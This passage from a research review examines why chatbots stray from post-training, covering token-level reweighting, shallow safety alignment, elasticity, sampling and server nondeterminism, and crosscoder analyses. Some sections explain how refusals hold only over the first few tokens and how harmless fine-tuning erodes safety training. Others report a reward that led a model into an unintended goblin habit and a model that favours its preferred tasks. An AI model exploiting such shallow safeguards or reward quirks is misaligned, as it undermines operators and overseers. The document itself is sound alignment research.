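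These figures can make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model predicted each token from the text the assistant had already produced. In a 200-token reply, if 7.8% of tokens shifted, there would be about 16 places where the base model would probably have produced something else. If the base model had been generating the text alone, the first of these could have led to a completely different document.

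Ranks also don't show how probable a token is. A token can rank first with a probability of 30% in the base model and 99% in the assistant. The position counts as unshifted, but with random sampling the base model would produce a different token 70% of the time and the assistant only 1% of the time. Post-training could therefore make a chatbot much more consistent without changing any top-ranked token.

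### What the output layer can and cannot explain

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. A language model's final layer, the output layer, turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score for each token. They froze the rest of a base model and trained only this layer to imitate the chat version's token probabilities. The modified model could choose words differently, but using only information the base model had already computed.

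The new output layer was enough to make the base version of Llama 2 7B as safe as the chat version on a set of harmful requests. The unmodified base model gave harmful replies 66% of the time, and the other two gave none. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the base model solved 3.7%, the modified model 14% and the chat model 23%. Across the 7B and 13B versions, the new output layer recovered an average of 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness.

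One problem asked for the total cost of some pastries. The unmodified base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, the change in style improved the model's method. It began "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models at different points in their replies. The new output layer removed almost all the difference between them in roughly the first ten tokens, but much less of it later. In these models, refusing harmful requests looks mostly like reweighting, while some of the improvement in reasoning needed changes deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether following an operator's instructions is more like refusal or reasoning in this respect.

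### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are a harder test for the superficial alignment hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with much smaller models of 1.5 billion parameters. It counted the positions where the smaller model's top token differed from the token the reasoning model had written.

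The disagreement rate between the reasoning model and a small base model, or a small instruction-tuned one, fell to about 20% early in the reply, then rose and stayed at around 30%. The differences clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Lin and colleagues had found that ordinary assistants become more like their base models as a reply continues, but this reasoning model did not. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

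Part of the disagreement could come from comparing a 32-billion-parameter model with one about a twentieth of its size. But disagreement with the large model was much lower throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family, so size can't be the whole explanation. A comparison with the 32-billion-parameter base model would have better separated the effect of size from that of training.

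*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, makes such a comparison for Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It compares the models' full token distributions, not just their top choices, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed log 2. On competition problems, the distributions showed almost no change at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, a conservative method, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

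Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits the reweighting view well. But supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so the result doesn't extend to post-training as a whole. This difference may also help explain what Li and colleagues found, because DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on text from a larger reasoning model.

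A few changes can have a large effect. The SimpleRL model solved about 25.5% of the problems, compared with 8.2% for the base model. The Qwen team had the trained model write the answers but took an average of 29 tokens per answer from the base model, at points where the two disagreed most. Accuracy fell back to the base model's level, though the replacement words mostly looked reasonable. DAPO had reached 44.8%, and erasing its improvement took about 173 tokens, or roughly 10% of each answer.

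A reply can therefore consist almost entirely of text the base model would also have written and still depend on a few choices it would not have made. But the experiment measured success at mathematics and swapped many tokens at chosen places, so it doesn't show how often ordinary sampling makes a reply go wrong, or whether a few unlucky tokens would make a customer-service bot break a rule.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, by the same team, suggests why training without a penalty changes so few positions. The size of the training signal for a sampled token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.95 for one at 5%, so training hardly changes text that the model already predicts confidently.

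In one experiment, preventing a model from sampling the least likely tokens during training, so that it chose only from the top 95% of the probability, substantially reduced its mathematics performance. Reinforcement learning seems to draw on outputs the base model could produce but rarely did, so a reply with a low base probability won't necessarily stay rare after training.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

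Several of these studies found the biggest differences at the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in refusals. They paired 330 harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between a chat model and its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

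In these tests the chat model differed sharply from the base model in how it would begin an answer, but much less in how it would continue a harmful answer already under way. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Refusals from Llama 2's chat version also began in very uniform ways, opening with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests.

The base models seemed mostly safe when given little more than the opening of a refusal. Without one, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just declined to do.

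Training puts little pressure on the model to change what it would write after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write examples in which the assistant starts giving harmful instructions and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one.

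### Why learning concentrates in the first tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from the tendency of language models to continue text in the direction it has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. The strict form of this assumption is that after some position in a reply, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

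The argument again depends on the factor 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal that raises this token's score has a strength of 0.95. If the base model, once the refusal has begun, gives each later token a probability of 98%, the signal for each of those tokens is only 0.02. Training therefore mostly changes how the reply begins.

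Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. At late positions, the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to a change in its parameters is below

C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the token scores. With ε = 0.02, the square root is 0.2. Theorem 2.1 extends the result over many training steps. The first step barely changes the late positions, so the base model's confidence there nearly survives, and the next step barely changes them either.

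Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues tested it in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off at what they describe as around 0.5, rather than close to 1. With ε = 0.5 the square root equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Individual tokens with probabilities near 1 will still get very little signal, but the proof doesn't establish how strong the overall effect is.

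The theorem also requires small training steps, and the permitted size shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. This restriction suits light fine-tuning better than the long post-training of a current commercial model, which could change late positions too. Qi and colleagues extended the effect of training to later positions by using examples that return to a refusal after a harmful start.

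All this evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests, and none of these studies tested operators' rules. If training on those rules works in a similar way, whether a bot follows a rule would often depend on the first few words of its reply. A bot that opens with "I can only help with bookings" would probably keep to the rule, and one that opens with "He" would probably go on to discuss the politician. Random variation at the first token would then matter much more than variation later.

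### Elasticity

A base model's influence could also return after post-training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further fine-tuning tends to push an assistant back towards its pre-training behaviour. They call this elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A good code can store a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token at 50% takes one bit and a token at 12.5% takes three. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it well, and training the model amounts to making the compressed data smaller.

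Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path from the root is a possible sequence of tokens. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. When a model trains on several datasets, its tree is an average of their trees, weighted by dataset size, so a very large dataset has far more influence than a small one.

Theorem 3.2 describes what happens when someone adds a little more data. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set for further fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

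dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Both rates are positive, so the new data make the model worse at both older datasets, but the alignment data suffer about k times as much. If there were 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The three datasets must be separate, and each must follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. They also model training as if all the data were compressed together, with each dataset weighted in proportion to its size.

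Real training presents examples in order, and the latest ones can have much more influence than their number suggests, which is why 1,000 of them can turn a text predictor into an assistant. Reinforcement learning fits the theorem even less well, because it trains on rewards for the model's own replies and not on a fixed collection of text. The theorem therefore describes an idealised compressor, and experiments are needed to show whether language models behave like one.

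In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on one dataset and saved copies after one third, two thirds and all of it. They then trained an earlier copy on the replies of a later one, which they call forward alignment, and a later copy on the replies of an earlier one, which they call inverse alignment. They did this with three pairs of copies for each combination of three models and three datasets. The training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons.

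Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 for inverse alignment against 0.1721 for forward alignment in one comparison for Llama 2 7B on a truthfulness dataset. The largest difference was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The agreement across all 27 comparisons is unlikely to be chance, but it has other possible explanations. The two directions use different replies, and those from earlier copies may be easier to predict. A later copy has also passed through the earlier copy's state during training. In addition, no comparison went all the way back to the base model.

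In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for what they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster once the negative or unsafe training began. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pre-training behaviour.

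Some decline was bound to happen, because the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, and a model that starts with a higher score can also drop further. The scores would show a return to the base model only if they settled near its level even when the new data pushed toward scores beyond it. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text would be a better test, because that text wouldn't teach the opposite of the first round.

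Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. Larger models may simply learn faster from a few examples, whatever those examples teach. Ji and colleagues leave the exact relationship with size to future work, and all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

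Even if elasticity is real, it applies only when someone trains a model further. An operator that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own support transcripts might accidentally weaken the vendor's safety training. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that harmless data can do this. Emergent misalignment also follows fine-tuning, although it needn't be a return to the base model. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while customers talk to it, so elasticity can't explain a lapse that appears partway through a conversation or in only one of two identical runs.

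## The view that the inconsistency comes from later training, sampling and serving

A chatbot can reply differently to the same prompt even when nobody has changed the model. The third view is that much of what looks like reversion to the base model comes from the random choice of tokens, the computers that run the model, or side effects of post-training. Companies have traced some of these lapses to a specific piece of code or a specific reward, but nobody has done so for a lapse blamed on the base model.

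### A reply with a 3% chance

Suppose a customer mentions an election to the airline's chatbot, and the bot has a 97% chance of keeping to bookings and a 3% chance of giving a political opinion. If 1,000 customers send the same message, about 30 will get a political opinion, even if nothing malfunctions.

When there are only two options, temperature has a simple effect on the odds:

odds at temperature T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

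Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds. The table shows the effect for the election message and for a harder one, such as a pasted political argument, where the opinion is the more likely reply.

| Temperature | Opinion, if 3% at T = 1 | Opinion, if 60% at T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 64% |
| 1 | 3% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 55% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the first figure goes to 0% and the second to 100%. A low temperature therefore makes the bot more predictable in both cases, but with the pasted argument this means it breaks the rule more reliably. The formula also assumes that a single draw determines whether the bot breaks the rule. If the bot can start discussing politics at several points in a reply, each point has its own probability of a violation.

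Many services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, although the model itself gives every token a probability above zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and sets the rest to zero. With p = 0.95, only the 97% option would remain, and the opinion could never appear. It could still appear at thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives as typical for Claude.

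Sampling can have more serious consequences when a chatbot can act as well as talk. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support bot that chooses between looking up an order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. With their invented scores, the chance of denial is 1.9% at a temperature of 1 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. A single draw can change what happens to a refund, and the outcome becomes part of the context for everything the bot does next. They also point out that requests that look identical often aren't, because the account data or the retrieved documents have changed.

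### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, a model does not choose tokens at random, yet commercial services can still give different replies to the same prompt. Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

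A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the scores. Busy servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the software on the graphics processor splits up the additions according to the dimensions of the batch. One user's request can therefore slightly change the scores in another user's conversation.

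Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that identical runs produce different outputs mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a vendor of code-editing models, reports that the lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

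The lab then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B afterwards gave identical output in 1,000 runs. This is good evidence for the lab's explanation, since the variation disappeared along with its suspected cause.

The fix made the lab's test take about 61.5% longer to run, and engineers on SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why these methods are still used mostly for debugging and verification.

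Batch size isn't the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) reported tests of caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the start of a conversation and reuses them when the next message arrives. The tests ran at temperature zero with one request at a time, so other users' requests could not affect the output. They covered 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns, with about ten requests per task.

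Without this reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. When the researchers turned reuse on for Qwen2.5-7B, the output changed in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. These rates are high partly because the tasks are long. In a task of ten requests, a chance of about 5% per request of introducing the first difference would produce the lower rate, and about 16% the higher one. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

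Such tiny numerical changes can reverse a choice only when two tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, they wouldn't turn a 97% preference for bookings into a political opinion. But they could change a harmless word early in the reply, which could then affect a later choice. Server noise is therefore a good explanation for differences in wording, but a poor one for a sudden insult from a bot that strongly favours a refusal.

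### Faults in the service

A server can also simply be broken. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse.

One bug, introduced by a change meant to speed up the servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. People who asked a question in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The base model in the University of Washington slides also drifted into Chinese, after working out 2 + 2, but it was a text predictor working as designed. The two cases would be easy to confuse from the transcripts alone.

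Another bug, in the step that picks out the most likely tokens, sometimes dropped the most likely one. If this happened at the first word of the airline bot's reply, the 97% option would be removed, leaving only the 3% option. Anthropic doesn't report a case like that, but a fault in a few lines of code could in this way make a chatbot say something its training had made rare. The bug was hard to find because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

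The remaining bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. Some people therefore had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

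In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of problems in the product built around the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Someone who saw only the conversation might have called this persona drift. A new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten replies, also contributed to worse code. Anthropic wrote that the changes reached different users on different schedules, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

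Outsiders can't check these accounts, and a company may prefer to blame its servers rather than its model. But Anthropic gave dates, rates and, for the 2025 bugs, samples of the code involved. Its explanations also account for when the problems began and ended, which a general tendency of base models can't.

### Habits that post-training created

Other lapses come from the model itself, but post-training may contribute more to them than the base model does. One possible example is Claude Haiku 4.5's answer about 3 + 5 = 8, which began with "No" although the model's preliminary reasoning had just confirmed the sum.

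Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They suggest that the model predicts an Assistant that is knowledgeable but also answers "No" to simple yes/no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. They cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found similar reversals in several companies' assistants. The comparison explains the contradiction but not where the bias towards "No" came from. It may come from too many trick questions in post-training, but a base model could also have learned it from web text, where people seldom ask whether 3 + 5 = 8 unless there is a catch.

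There is better evidence about the origin of another habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. An obvious guess would be that the habit came from fantasy stories in the pre-training data.

OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to use playful language, which could account for some of the difference. But OpenAI also found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward used to train the personality tended to score answers with "goblin"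 or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The KL formula doesn't predict this, because it optimizes the policy for each prompt separately, so a reward under one prompt would leave the replies to another unchanged. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it under one prompt can change its replies to others.

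OpenAI thinks the model's own answers also strengthened the habit. Its answers during reinforcement learning mentioned more creatures, and some of them became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. Its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI resorted to instructing its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reprints the instruction.

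OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Still, the case shows that post-training can cause a strange and apparently spontaneous habit. It also suggests that a reward meant for a different product could change how an operator's chatbot behaves.

### Chance in fine-tuning

An operator who fine-tunes a model adds another source of variation, because training involves random choices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned each of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two collections of 14,624 everyday instructions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices,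 and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

They then gave every saved model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, versions of Llama trained with the same data and settings fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 added to the effect of the seed. An operator who trained one version and tested it once could easily mistake a lucky result for a safe configuration.

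Fine-tuning on harmless data made the models less safe in every combination. Llama trained on its own answers was far less harmful than Llama trained on human-written answers to the same questions. The damage therefore seems to come from what is new in the data, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

Elasticity would also predict that harmless data weaken safety training, but there may be a simpler explanation. With the safety questions removed, the examples contained hardly any refusals, so the models may just have learned to answer everything. It is also unclear how much safety training the models had to lose, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but gives the names of versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training.

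### Does post-training narrow the range of replies?

Post-training can make a model's replies more or less uniform, depending on the context. In the airline example from the reweighting view, training divided the odds of a breach by about 148. In a context where the bot would have broken the rule half the time, the rate fell to 0.67%, and the chance that two identical runs would differ on the rule fell from 50% to 1.3%. In a context where it would have broken the rule 99% of the time, the rate fell to 40%, but the chance of a difference rose from 2% to 48% because the untrained model had broken the rule almost every time.

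The measurements are also mixed. Llama 2's chat version showed little variety in its refusals, opening almost all of them with one of two phrases. But in Fraser and colleagues' tests, repeated safety measurements of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When Mistral complied with requests for hate speech, its replies were more toxic on average after fine-tuning, and their toxicity varied more. The toxicity of Llama's replies changed much less. All these results concern harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how varied a chatbot's ordinary replies are.

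### Bias and variance

So far, "inconsistent" has covered both a bot that fails at random and one that fails only on certain questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

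Two chatbots tested on the same 100 questions could each break a rule in 3% of conversations but differ in error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose the first has a 3% chance of a breach on every question. Its squared bias on each question is 0.03² = 0.0009 and its variance is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, so its error-incoherence is 97%. If the second always breaks the rule on three of the questions and never on the other 97, its error-incoherence is zero. An operator could repair the second chatbot by finding those three questions, but the first chatbot's breaches aren't confined to particular questions.

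Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the example questions placed before the real one, so some of the variance on those tasks reflects sensitivity to the input rather than strict run-to-run variation.

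Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

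In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both. On hard questions, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. Similarly, taking a majority vote among three independent replies would reduce a 3% rate of breaching an operator's rule to about 0.3%, but it would raise a 60% rate to 65%.

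Hägele and colleagues' result supports the third view in one respect, because it shows that much of the error in these models does not repeat from one sample to the next. But they didn't investigate the mechanism or compare the models with their base versions. A high share of variance means that failures are irregular, and they could be irregular whatever made them possible.

### Several causes at once

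Defenders of either earlier view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still ask why the airline's bot had a 3% chance of giving an opinion at all. Sampling explains only why one customer got the opinion and the next did not.

That number could have arisen in at least two ways. The base model might have given an opinion 82% of the time in this context, and post-training might have divided the odds by 148. Or the base model might have done so only 0.1% of the time, and a badly chosen reward might have multiplied the odds by 31. An operator who repeated the message would see the same behaviour from both bots, and halving the temperature would reduce the rate to 0.1% in both. The operator could tell the two cases apart only by comparing the bot's probabilities with the base model's.

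In the first history, the lapse depends on both the base model's strong tendency and random sampling. Without that tendency, the opinion would be far too rare to worry about. The chatbot would also always give the alternative, which had a 97% probability, if it didn't sample randomly. The Thai greeting in an English answer is different because the faulty server itself made the greeting likely, so neither the base model nor post-training had to.

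## How much of the base model is changed by post-training

The persona and reweighting views assume that much of the base model survives post-training. On the third view, the causes of inconsistency lie in what post-training adds, so evidence of large changes would support it. The evidence suggests that most of the base model survives, but that some changes affect behaviour well beyond the dialogues developers train on.

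### Writing outside a dialogue

Claude Opus 4.6 turned the unformatted request for a cat poem into a notebook file and competently filled in the fields that usually end such a file, including a Python version number, 3.12.7. Although strange as a reply, this is a reasonable guess at how a document might continue. Marks and colleagues consider this behaviour typical, though they print only one such completion and give no counts.

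Post-training does little to discourage this behaviour. Almost all of its examples are dialogues, so a model gets hardly any training signal for text without the chat template. If post-training affected only text in that template, removing the template would always bring back the base model.

In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when given anthrax instructions that stopped at the number of the second step, where a text predictor would normally continue the list. Marks and colleagues don't report what its base model did with the same text.

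They found a subtler effect with a coin toss. A human message tells the model that the toss will decide which of two tasks it gets. If the coin lands heads, the model has to work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, which Anthropic had found to be among its most preferred tasks. If it lands tails, the model has to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

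Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They tested each pair twice, swapping which side of the coin led to which task, because a model might write "heads" more often regardless of the task. Across these 50 versions, the post-trained model still favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

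The model was completing the user's words here, which it is rarely trained to do in post-training. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, it may have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. A simpler possibility is that safety training made the model less likely to produce any text that leads towards a harmful task. Testing it on pairs of harmless tasks, where the Assistant prefers one to the other, would help to distinguish this from a broader preference.

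### Shared features and new ones

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm or secrecy.

Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which dictionaries learned from a base model usually also described the chat model well. This suggests that post-training does not usually rebuild a model's concepts. Exceptions include the first version of Gemma 2B, whose parameters changed unusually much during post-training.

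Shared features can also underlie behaviour that appears only after further training. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This fits the persona view, as does the earlier finding that the Assistant Axis already affects base models.

To look for features that post-training had added, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If c is the length of a feature's direction in the chat model and b its length in the base model, then

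Δ = ½ · (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b))

A feature equally important to both models scores 0.5, and one useless to the base model scores 1. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as chat-only if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Standard crosscoder training produced 3,176 chat-only features, but about two thirds of them were also found in the base model. This method penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. A method without this penalty found 134 chat-only features, only one of which was also found in the base model. These 134 made up about 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728 features.

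Many of the new features have an obvious use in a chatbot. Some respond to particular reasons for refusing a request, others to false claims by the user or to a requested response length. One responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template markers.

A small share of the dictionary can still have a large effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the contribution of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, about 2% of the dictionary, removed half of the KL divergence from the real chat model over the early tokens of a reply. The next 1,588 removed only 6%.

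Another test used the chat model's activations at the template markers and the base model's everywhere else. This closed at least as much of the gap as the 1,588 features had. The result helps explain why a missing template matters so much, since many of the changes that make the model an assistant act at those markers.

The 0.2% figure is probably a poor estimate of how much post-training changed. Even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies, so some of the change is in activity it doesn't capture. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find inherited ones. On the other hand, the crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different text. Most of this work also concerns only one layer of a small model.

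### Rewired or gated

Post-training could also change how a model combines the concepts it already has. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pre-training. One prompt states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then begins the same sentence again and stops before the answer. The model will write "Tokyo" if it relies on the prompt and "Moscow" if it relies on its stored knowledge.

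They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 764 such prompts (870 for Gemma). They also tried longer prompts that supported the false claim with several sentences of invented evidence. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

| Model | Bare claim: base | Bare claim: tuned | Longer passage: base | Longer passage: tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
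| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false claim, but it changed their response to the longer passage little. Pandere and colleagues attribute the difference to the passage's evidence and coherence. The passage also repeats the false answer three to five times, which could explain part of the difference.

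Pandere and colleagues then asked whether tuning had rewired the model, so that different parts now determined the choice, or gated it, so that the same parts determined the choice with different strengths. These parts are attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. They estimated how much each head affected the choice and compared lists of the most influential heads before and after tuning. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share nine heads score 9/11, or 0.82.

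The average overlap was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. The researchers had decided in advance that a score above 0.6 would indicate gating and one below 0.3 would indicate rewiring, so Qwen only just met the threshold for gating. The connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 for Qwen, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama, so gating describes the heads better than the connections.

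An intervention supports the same conclusion. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer reduced Gemma's rate of following the bare claim by 83 percentage points in the base version and 34 in the tuned version, leaving little of the behaviour in either. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average.

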